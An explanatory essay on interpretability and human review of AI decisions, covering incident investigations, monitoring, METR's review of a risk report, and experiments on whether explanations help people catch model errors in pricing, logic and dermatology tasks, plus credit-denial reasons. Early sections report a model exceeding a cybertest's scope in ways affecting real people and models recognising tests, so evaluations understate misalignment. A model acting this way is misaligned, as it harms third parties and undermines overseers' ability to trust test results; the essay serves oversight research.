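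Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a harder case, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 test runs, Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability.

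Interpretability may explain an episode well, but someone first has to know which episode to examine. Anthropic found the incidents mostly by searching text. It first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed that the scan had missed some, which led it to the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

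A monitor that reads activations could raise an alarm while the model is working, even if the model writes nothing suspicious. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text. Lindsey cautions that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Two laboratories change course

The field originally aimed for a complete account of how a network works. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from this goal over the previous year. It would instead work directly on safety problems and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller tasks that stand in for those problems. The podcast host Robert Wiblin reports that Neel Nanda, who leads the team, thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

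In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda describes how Anthropic's researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised when it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was hard to interpret. The researchers reduced this awareness by shifting the model's activations in a chosen direction, a fairly simple technique that worked better than more complicated ones. Measured misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. An overseer who had seen only the 0% would have been too confident, and correcting that impression didn't require a complete account of the model.

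Some people think this gives up too much. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can predict what the most important breakthroughs will be good for, and asks how Newton or Darwin could have justified their work that way. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects that when researchers must beat simpler methods on a practical score, work survives if it scores well, even if it produces little understanding. These objections have some merit, but an overseer with a model to check this year can't wait for a complete theory, and a practical score at least shows whether a method helped with something.

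Anthropic's team announced in December 2026 that its priorities had shifted in a similar way over the past year. It had spent years trying to break models into components and describe how the components interact, but found a complete account difficult to reach. Lindsey says the team now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its reasons include the growing need to investigate incidents and the worry that written reasoning will become less revealing.

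The laboratories that did much to develop the mechanistic view no longer expect to be able to explain a model's full mechanism to an overseer soon. They instead offer partial evidence about particular behaviours, which is a more modest proposal but easier to test.

### What a mechanism can show about a decision

Suppose the lender in the invented example replaces its scorecard with a language model that reads each applicant's file. The model refuses the applicant with the mistyped card limit, and a researcher produces a perfect attribution graph. Features for "90% utilisation" activate features for "heavy debts", which activate "refuse". The graph shows each step accurately, but the refusal is still wrong because her utilisation is 30%. The graph would show which figure to check, as a good reason code would, but somebody would still have to compare that figure with her card agreement.

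A graph could help her more if the model had relied on something it shouldn't have. Suppose the model inferred her ethnic background from her name and address, and the features representing it contributed to the refusal. If an auditor suppressed those features and the refusal became an approval, the auditor would have strong evidence of discrimination. Neither the lender's list of reasons nor the model's own explanation would probably mention it.

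Finding no such features proves much less. The influence of her background could be in the parts of the graph that researchers prune, in the error nodes they can't interpret, or in how the model directs its attention, which the graph leaves out. The dictionary might also have no feature for it. An attribution graph is therefore better at showing that a model used a bad reason than at showing that it didn't.

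Hardly any applicant or loan officer could read the graph anyway. Lindsey and colleagues say their interface is fairly complex and takes time to master. They describe the labels as very rough and the published diagrams as simplifications that involved subjective choices. Experts may misread the diagrams too, since data scientists have misread much simpler explanation tools. Lindsey and colleagues hope interpretability will let medical staff combine a model's reasoning with their own, but a doctor, like the loan officer, would need someone to translate the graph first.

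In most cases the developer examines the model's internals, since it has the model, the tools and the specialists. Outsiders then receive only a summary that the developer has written about its own product.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, completed in August 2026, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. The argument includes the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

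METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the companies that make them, reviewed this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report's internal version and describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions in response to its comments.

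The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

A reviewer can't do much more than this with only a document. Jurkovic and colleagues could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, and they found a gap that Anthropic's own summary might not have revealed. But they couldn't tell from the report whether the evidence itself was right. If Anthropic had misread a model's activations, or examined the wrong ones, METR would have needed access to the model to find out.

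The internal document included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful reader of the published report would have come away with too favourable a view.

METR's access has since improved. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), says Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and it can't veto their publication of a risk analysis.

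But better access for METR doesn't necessarily mean better evidence for everyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR could disclose the removals and list what was missing where it mattered. A regulator who reads the assessment must still trust METR's judgement on those points, much as METR had to trust Anthropic's in the earlier review.

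### Would readable text close the gap?

Defenders of the mechanistic view can reply that much of this difficulty comes from graphs, and that tools which produce text are removing it. A loan officer who can't interpret an attribution graph can understand a sentence such as "the model is treating this applicant as heavily indebted". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have also released their training code and a set of trained autoencoders for popular open models, whose weights anyone can download, so outsiders can use these tools without asking the developer. For a closed model such as Claude, the developer still has to run the tool or give someone else access.

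The reply is convincing about expertise, but it creates the new problem of how to tell whether the text is true. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* points out that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can directly check a description of it. The training score measures how well the reconstructor recovers the activations, which is only indirectly related to the description's accuracy.

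Suppose the verbaliser writes that "the user is a nurse who is worried about money", and the part about money is invented. If the reconstructor has learned to ignore such remarks, the invention doesn't make the reconstruction worse, so training won't remove it. The two copies could also come to use a phrase that helps with reconstruction but means something different to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training doesn't explicitly reward text for being faithful or even interpretable. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more sharply that the verbaliser can hallucinate the thinking an overseer wants to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the text.

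Researchers can check the text indirectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their findings with those of other interpretability methods and varied the prompts. If a model has recognised a test, according to the text, a researcher can for instance make the prompt look less like a test and see whether the behaviour changes. Such checks take time and expertise, and the loan officer with one sentence on her screen can't do them. She is roughly in the position of someone reading a model's own account of its arithmetic, which was fluent and plausible but described a method the model hadn't used.

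For now, the text seems most useful as a lead. If a developer reads that a model may have recognised a test, they can investigate further, and they lose only some time if the text was wrong. But an applicant or a court that treated the same sentence as proof could reach the wrong decision.

### Measuring whether an explanation helps

Whether a feature or a graph is accurate is a separate question from whether it helps anybody. A straightforward way to measure help with prediction is to show people new inputs and ask what the model will do, giving the explanation to only some of them:

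gain = share correct with the explanation − share correct without it

The comparison is necessary because people can often guess a model's output from common sense. If 80% of people predict correctly with an attribution graph and 78% without one, the graph has added very little. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured prediction in a similar way in their experiments on apartment prices.

Researchers measuring error detection also have to count false alarms. Suppose reviewers see 100 answers, 10 of which are wrong. Without an explanation, they flag 4 of the wrong answers and 6 of the right ones. With an explanation, they flag 7 of the wrong answers but also 33 of the right ones. They catch more errors, but mostly because they are more suspicious of everything, and they now have 40 cases to check instead of 10.

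A test of repair would give two teams the same faulty model, but only one team would get interpretability tools. It would then compare how well each team removes the fault without causing new ones. This test comes closest to what developers want, and it guards against explanations that are satisfying to read but have no practical use.

Some existing measures resemble these but use language models in place of people. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents five new techniques for scoring a feature's label. A label describes a feature well if it lets a reader predict when the feature will be active. But the reader still needs to know how the feature affects the output, and then whether the output is right.

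Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a more demanding test. They gave AI agents a model deliberately made misaligned and asked them to find out what was wrong with it. Agents with a natural language autoencoder did better than agents with the comparison tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This is evidence that the autoencoder's text helps with an investigation. However, the test had a known answer, whereas in a real investigation nobody has planted a fault and there may not be one.

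An AI agent may also use the text differently from a human reviewer. It can read thousands of descriptions, notice that most of them are noise, and follow up on the few that recur. A loan officer with ten minutes for each file would see one or two, and might believe them. Researchers would have to test people in her position, with the same time and training, to find out whether the tools help her.

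## Does seeing a model's workings help people catch its errors?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this question most directly, in four experiments with 3,800 laypeople in the US. The experiments used a model of apartment prices so simple that anyone could work out its predictions by hand. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't adjust them later to fit the results.

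### Four experiments with apartment prices

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. Four groups also had help from a model that used either two of the facts or all eight. Some people saw the model's coefficients, the numbers by which it multiplies each fact, while others saw only the price it predicted. A fifth group had no model.

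The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same price to the nearest $100,000, so any difference between the groups had to come from how they presented the model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's price. On the ten apartments with ordinary layouts, accepting that price made sense because it was closer to the real one, on average, than people's own estimates were. But people with the two-feature formula strayed from the model's price about as much as people who had the eight-feature model with its coefficients hidden, even though they said they trusted the model slightly more, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

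The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would reject a bad price. They invented one of them, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, even in a one-bedroom apartment, so it gives a price of $1,516,000. All four groups with a model made higher estimates than the group without one. People who could see the coefficients corrected the model least.

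The other apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. It was the only apartment that the two versions of the model priced differently, but both overpriced it by more than $400,000. The groups' estimates differed from the model's price by similar amounts, but people who saw the coefficients still estimated the sale price less accurately, and people with no model were the most accurate.

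To check that Manhattan prices hadn't confused people, the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high. The results were much the same.

The third experiment changed the order of events. A thousand people estimated the price of all twelve apartments before they learned that there would be a model, and then revised their estimates after seeing its prices. This let the researchers calculate how much weight each person gave the model's advice:

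weight = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Here *u*₁ is the first estimate, *u*₂ is the revised one and *m* is the model's price. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a model price of $1,200,000 and moves to $900,000 gives the model's price a weight of 0.25. People gave about the same weight to the clear two-feature model as to the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients. This time, seeing the coefficients made no clear difference on the unusual apartments. People who saw the coefficients corrected the model better than their counterparts in the first two experiments, perhaps because making their own estimate first led them to notice the odd layouts.

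But that compares separate experiments, which also differed in what people had on the screen when they made their final estimate. In the third experiment it was their own first estimate, but in the first two it was their guess of the model's price. People who could see the model's coefficients had guessed high, and seeing that number may have pulled their own estimates upwards, an effect psychologists call anchoring. People who couldn't see the coefficients guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. Part of their advantage may therefore have come from misunderstanding the model.

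The fourth experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. For the unusual apartments, half the participants saw a red message noting the strange combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the bad price, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the difference disappeared for the 726-square-foot apartment and was no longer statistically significant for an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

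The researchers think the coefficients gave people too much to take in, so they overlooked the layout. This fits the results, but a formula with two coefficients isn't much to take in, and a message asking people to adjust their estimates would probably help whatever the cause. Another possibility is that a worked sum is persuasive, because seeing $1,050,000 for three bathrooms gives people a reason for the high price.

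A warning message works only if somebody knows in advance what an unusual case looks like. The odd layout was visible on the screen, but the invented applicant's file would not trigger a warning, because 90% utilisation isn't unusual.

All four experiments used one kind of model, apartments from one neighbourhood, and laypeople who were paid a flat fee regardless of how well they did. These participants most resemble members of the public or case reviewers on their first day, whereas an experienced estate agent might have recognised the three bathrooms as odd.

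The experiments also suggest that transparency can help developers find flaws in a model. The researchers read the coefficient for bathrooms and saw that the model would misprice an apartment if someone added bathrooms and nothing else, so they knew which apartments to invent. They point out that this would have been difficult with a black box. However, showing participants the same coefficients made them worse at noticing a bad price.

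### Reading too much into an explanation

People may also think an explanation covers more than it does. Xuan and colleagues showed participants four kinds of explanation: a description of the model's structure, a picture of where its decision changes, a counterfactual, and a list of how much each input counted. For each kind, people judged one statement that the explanation supported and one that it didn't address. For example, some people who see a counterfactual wrongly conclude that the factor in it mattered most.

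Participants understood the pictures and lists best, but they were also most likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. People who did this were more confident than those who recognised what the explanation left out. If a refused applicant's notice lists "credit utilisation", she could easily make the same kind of mistake by assuming that somebody has checked the figure, which the notice doesn't state.

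Developers make such mistakes too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanation tools. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise, which used US income data from 1994. For instance, they imitated careless handling of missing values by changing the age of one in ten high earners to 38, the average age in the data. The model's charts then showed income jumping at age 38.

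Six of the data scientists used an additive model with readable curves. The other five used SHAP, which calculates Shapley values, to explain a boosted-tree model. On average, the data scientists found 2.5 of the six problems. Four noticed something wrong with the ages, and only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three names. One participant looked at the jump and concluded: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

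The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model, but few voiced suspicion. Only 18.3% of all participants rated the model's readiness to deploy as low, and fewer than 6% could accurately explain what the score on a chart for a single prediction meant.

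Participants read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and those who saw its rearranged charts were more sceptical of the model. These results support the case for readable models, at least for developers, though some of the difference may come from how the two tools draw their charts. People with more experience of machine learning were also more reluctant to deploy the model.

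Good instruction may also help. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports that most of the ten machine-learning practitioners it studied used an explanation tool successfully despite struggling with concepts behind it. It recommends well-designed tutorials even for experienced users. But Kaur et al. (2024) cite several studies in which both practitioners and ordinary users trusted such tools too much.

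### Agreeing with right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in many early experiments where explanations seemed to improve people's decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people agree with the AI therefore raised their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. People who had the AI's advice and an explanation reached 75%, but they would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

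Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the people. They recruited 1,626 online workers and gave each one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, or answering logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy, so they had a reason to think for themselves.

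On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. With an explanation as well, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations brought no significant improvement on the other two tasks either.

The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A small gain on many cases can cancel out a large loss on a few. Suppose an AI is right on 84 cases out of 100, and its explanations lead people to get 2% more of those right but 10% fewer of the other 16. They gain about 1.7 cases and lose 1.6, so the average barely moves even though they are much worse at catching errors.

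This could happen with the logic questions because participants read a competent argument for the AI's recommended answer even when it was wrong. One of the researchers wrote a short supporting argument for each answer, including the wrong ones, because no program at the time could write adequate explanations. A modern language model can produce such arguments automatically.

For the book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by 5 percentage points when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could judge these reviews correctly by themselves, so they noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

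Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the evidence for a second answer when the AI was unsure. They agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers were no more accurate.

These participants reviewed cases without a case reviewer's training. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered a wider range of people, including doctors and students, by pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It found no significant effect from explanations or from showing the AI's confidence. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

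The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the two together beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the two together fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One of the studies shows both patterns. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

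Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. If so, a reviewer's skill may matter more than any explanation, and human review will tend to add less as models become better at the task than the people who check them.

### Language models and medical specialists

Most of the AI systems in those experiments are now old, and few could explain their outputs in sentences. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Their October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

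This time, explanations went with larger gains over people working alone. The authors treat this as a finding to investigate further, since they tested many factors and the experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. The larger gains also aren't evidence that people catch more errors. If the AI is usually better than the person, she will gain simply by agreeing with it more often. To find out whether she catches errors, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the AI was wrong.

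*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, all but three of whom had finished their specialist training. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then after seeing a response from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and uses a language model to write an answer with citations. Before deciding whether to change their own answer, the physicians judged whether each cited source supported CORA's.

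The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With CORA's help, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. The outcome depended strongly on what they thought of the citations.

| Case | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
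| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

It was reasonable for the physicians to trust answers that seemed to have support. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them found a supporting source, and 66% of the time when they didn't. But trusting such answers doesn't protect against a wrong answer that comes with a convincing source. In 15 of 23 such cases, the physician gave up a correct answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the citations at random. Some of those questions may have been harder, so that the physicians were already less sure of their answers.

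The counts also imply that CORA's answers were right in about 87.5% of the cases, more often than the physicians were with its help. This matches the pattern in both of Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews. It doesn't mean a clinic should do without the physician, because she can examine the patient and ask questions, while the test cases came with all the facts written down.

### When an explanation makes an answer cheap to check

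The evidence so far suggests that explanations mostly make people agree with the model, but not always. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with LSAT questions in which a language model's explanations improved people's decisions both when the model was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Recovered when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
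|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| The answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The answer with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The recovery rate improved, whereas it would have fallen if the explanations had only made people more trusting. The explanations probably helped because everything needed to check a logic question is on the page. The reader can compare each step of the argument with the passage and see where it goes wrong, which takes less effort than solving the question from scratch. Even so, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

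This result conflicts with that of Bansal and colleagues, who also used LSAT questions but found that explanations did harm when the AI was wrong. They compared explanations with a display of the AI's confidence, and wrote the arguments by hand to make each answer sound convincing. A language model's argument for a wrong answer might have more obvious gaps. If so, the benefit could shrink as better models produce better arguments for their wrong answers.

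The cost of checking matters because a sensible reviewer won't check everything. If *p* is the chance that a decision is wrong, *L* is the loss from missing the error and *c* is the cost of a check that would find it, the check is worthwhile when

*c* < *p* × *L*.

Suppose one file in 50 contains an error and each missed error costs a lender $200. Checking a file is then worth up to $4. If a loan officer's time costs $30 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $5, which is more than it is worth, but a one-minute check costs only 50 cents. An explanation that cuts the time from ten minutes to one could therefore lead her to catch errors she would otherwise have had good reason not to look for.

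For the applicant with the mistyped card limit, such an explanation might be "utilisation 90%, based on a limit of $3,000". She can compare that with her card agreement in a few seconds. CORA's citations were harder to check. A physician could quickly see whether a source agreed with CORA's answer, but had more difficulty telling whether it applied to the case in the question.

The wording of an explanation may also affect how much people rely on it. In a study reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), members of the public judged whether AI output was accurate. The language-model explanations in the study recommended a decision outright, and the paper suggests that explanations which only supply evidence might reduce over-reliance. For example, the model could make the case for and against a claim, which the paper says has shown promise in fact-checking but may not eliminate the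 problem. The paper also suggests that professionals who care about data quality may be less inclined than the public to accept a language model's explanation.

### When people commit to a judgement first

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people who use a model at work should make their own prediction before seeing the model's. Their third experiment gives this some support, since people who had estimated the prices first seemed better at correcting the unusual ones.

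The physicians in the dermatology study all committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, but that didn't always protect them from its errors. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept the right answer in only 31 of 48 cases. They might have done even worse if they had seen CORA's answer first, but the study had no such group for comparison.

Judging first at least creates useful evidence. Chanda and colleagues could count the 23 spoiled answers only because they had a record of each physician's initial judgment. A hospital or lender that kept similar records could find out how often its staff abandon correct decisions, and an auditor could check the figures.

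The first judgement also has to be independent, which is difficult for someone who uses the same model every day. In a pilot for the third experiment, people alternated between making their own estimate and seeing the model's price. Those with the two-feature formula soon made first estimates close to the model's price before seeing it, probably because they had learned that a bathroom was worth $350,000. A loan officer who has worked with one scorecard for years may likewise agree with it before she sees the result.

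Judging first also takes time, because the reviewer has to do the work that the model was meant to save her. A lender could limit this extra work by asking for an independent judgement on only a random sample of files. That would be enough to measure how well its staff catch errors, but it would protect only the applicants in the sample.

### Laws that rely on human review

Many laws depend on a person's ability to catch an algorithm's mistakes. European data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system. Washington State lets public agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

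In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar Ben Green examines 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines of this kind and argues that they have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do the checking these policies expect of them. Second, because of this, the policies give agencies a false sense of security about faulty tools and let agencies and vendors shift the blame onto the front-line staff who make the final decision. The San Francisco shooting case fits this description, because the judge made the final decision and missed the mistake in the form.

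Green proposes that a government agency should justify in writing why it needs an algorithm, with evidence that its staff can oversee it as the agency intends. The public could then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm until it had approval. Green doesn't want to abolish human review or ban all government algorithms.

A defender of the existing laws could reply that Green sets the bar too high, because both of Vaccaro and colleagues' reviews suggest that people make better decisions on average with AI than alone, and the dermatologists improved a great deal. This is a good argument for giving officials an AI tool. It is a weaker defense of a law that relies on officials to catch the tool's errors, because people can improve on average while letting most of those errors through.

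A better reply to Green is that some reviewers, as the bird photographs suggest, are more accurate than the tool they check and can use it well while correcting its mistakes. His evidence may be too pessimistic about these people. But his proposal allows for them, since an agency whose staff are good at catching errors should be able to show it.

Meaningful evidence may be harder to get. People in an experiment often suspect some of the advice is wrong, and they have little else to do. A benefits officer may go weeks without meeting an error and has a queue of cases waiting, so she could do much worse than the same person in a laboratory. An agency could also choose an easy test. Green's plan relies on outsiders to notice if it does, but none of these experiments tested how well auditors or regulators catch errors.

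Agencies could get more realistic evidence from their own offices. For example, a manager could add 50 files with known mistakes to the normal workload, some with a mistyped figure and some with a wrong recommendation. The manager would remove them before anyone acted on them. If the staff caught only five, the agency would know that its human review was a weak safeguard. It could then try showing staff the source of each figure, or asking for their own decision first, and see whether they caught more mistakes without rejecting more correct files.

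## Do the stated reasons match what the model did?

A loan officer who checks a figure's source will catch a mistake only if that figure affected the decision. If high utilisation caused a refusal but the notice lists late payments, she and the applicant will both check the payment record, find it correct and let the decision stand. They can't tell from the wording that the reason is wrong, because "late payments" is just as easy to read when it isn't the real reason.

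Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did with a particular input. The law requires faithful explanations from lenders, whose stated reasons must accurately describe the factors they scored. Faithfulness is hard to measure because the standard tests can give conflicting results about which explanation is more faithful.

### Three tests, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small invented model with four factors, A to D. Suppose its score in favour of refusing an applicant is 20. To test an explanation, researchers replace some of the applicant's values with neutral ones and see how far the score falls.

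The infidelity test applies to explanations that give each factor a number. It treats the numbers as predictions of how far the score will fall when the factors change, and averages the squared errors. The sufficiency test keeps only the factors that the explanation names and replaces the rest. If the named factors were enough to produce the refusal, the score should hardly fall. The comprehensiveness test replaces the named factors and keeps the rest, so the score should fall a long way if the explanation is good.

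Replacing the factors one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations, each naming the two factors it gives the highest numbers.

| Numbers for A, B, C, D | Factors named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Fall when only the named factors stay (lower is better) | Fall when the named factors go (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
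| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each test. The first predicts the effect of every single replacement perfectly but does worst on the other two tests.

The two tests conflict because the factors interact. Factor A matters a lot when the other three are present, but A and B alone produce a score of only 1, while C and D alone produce 6. On a scorecard that just adds points, the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests would always agree about lists of the same length, because any points that don't come from the named factors must come from the others. Lenders often adopt machine learning to capture interactions, which improve accuracy but can also make the two tests conflict.

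An invented model can show that the tests may conflict, but not how often they do. Shanklin and colleagues think the tests can conflict because a bare list of factors is ambiguous. It could mean that the refusal depended on these factors, or that they were enough to bring it about. Both are factual claims, and a list can be right about one and wrong about the other. The researchers conclude that people should choose a test that suits the explanation's purpose. This is more hopeful than some of the research they cite, which found such measures too unreliable for real use.

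An applicant looking for a mistake mainly needs to know which entry would change the result if corrected. In this example, the infidelity test comes closest to identifying that entry, because it replaces one factor at a time. A lender that picked its explanations by either of the other tests would leave out factor A, which has by far the largest effect when changed alone.

### How a bank might calculate its reasons

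In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) describe a procedure for lenders that use complex models. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for the procedure.

The lender picks a reference profile, a set of values that the model would approve. It then divides the difference between the applicant's log-odds of default and the reference profile's among the factors. With an additive model, each factor's share can be found by subtraction. With interactions, the effect of changing one factor depends on which others have already changed, so the procedure averages each factor's effect over every possible order.

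For two factors there are two orders. Write *f* for the log-odds, *D*₁ and *D*₂ for the applicant's values, and *A*₁ and *A*₂ for the reference profile's. The first factor's contribution is

½ {[*f*(*D*₁, *D*₂) − *f*(*A*₁, *D*₂)] + [*f*(*D*₁, *A*₂) − *f*(*A*₁, *A*₂)]}.

The first bracket is the effect of changing factor 1 while factor 2 still has the applicant's value. The second is the effect of the same change when factor 2 has the reference value. The result is a form of Shapley value, and the contributions of all the factors add up exactly to the difference. The lender then names the factors with the largest contributions.

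The number of calculations doubles with each extra factor. Ten factors need 1,024 runs of the model and 20 need about a million, which Nair and colleagues regard as roughly the practical limit. They recommend combining inputs that measure nearly the same thing, which saves time and can also change the notice. In one example, they trained a neural network on simulated credit card customers and applied the procedure to an applicant with an 86% predicted risk of default. Two measures of late payment accounted for 31% and 29% of the difference, the age of her credit history for 27%, and a third measure of late payment for 17%. Her balances counted slightly in her favour, so these figures add up to more than 100%. A notice with two reasons would have listed late payment twice and omitted her credit history. After Nair and colleagues combined the overlapping measures, late payment accounted for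 76% and credit history came second with 30%.

### When two factors only matter together

Shanklin and colleagues give a simple example of how this procedure can steer an applicant away from an error. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments (delinquency) add 3 by themselves, and recent inquiries add 2.5.

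The procedure calculates utilisation's contribution by averaging its effect over both orders in which the two features can change. If utilisation changes to the reference value while the history is still short, the log-odds fall by 4. If the history has already changed, the penalty is gone and changing utilisation has no effect. The average is 2, and the same reasoning gives 2 for credit history.

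| Factor | Contribution under the procedure | Fall in log-odds if this factor alone changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice with two reasons therefore names delinquency and inquiries, although correcting utilisation would help her more than correcting either of them.

This can determine whether the applicant gets the loan. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 10%, and this applicant's log-odds are 1.5, a risk of 82%. If her high utilisation comes from a mistyped card limit, correcting it lowers her log-odds to −2.5, a risk of 8%, and she gets the loan. Removing only the delinquency would leave her at 18%, and removing only the inquiries would leave her at 27%. The notice would list the delinquency and the inquiries, which are both correct and wouldn't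 get her the loan if either were removed alone, and she would have no reason to check the card limit.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone fails in the opposite case, where a penalty of 4 applies if *either* of two factors is bad. If both are bad, changing one leaves the whole penalty in place, so each factor scores zero and the lender's notice leaves out both. The averaging procedure gives each factor 2, which is more sensible. If an applicant's file had been mixed up with a stranger's, both entries might be wrong, and she would need to know about both.

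Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases. They point out that dividing a joint effect avoids counting it twice, which is an advantage if a "principal reason" means a factor with a large share of the responsibility. But the regulation doesn't define the term that way, or in any way that settles which calculation to use. A lender could reasonably run both calculations, name the factors with the largest shares, and add any factor whose correction alone would reverse the refusal. The second calculation takes only one extra run of the model per factor.

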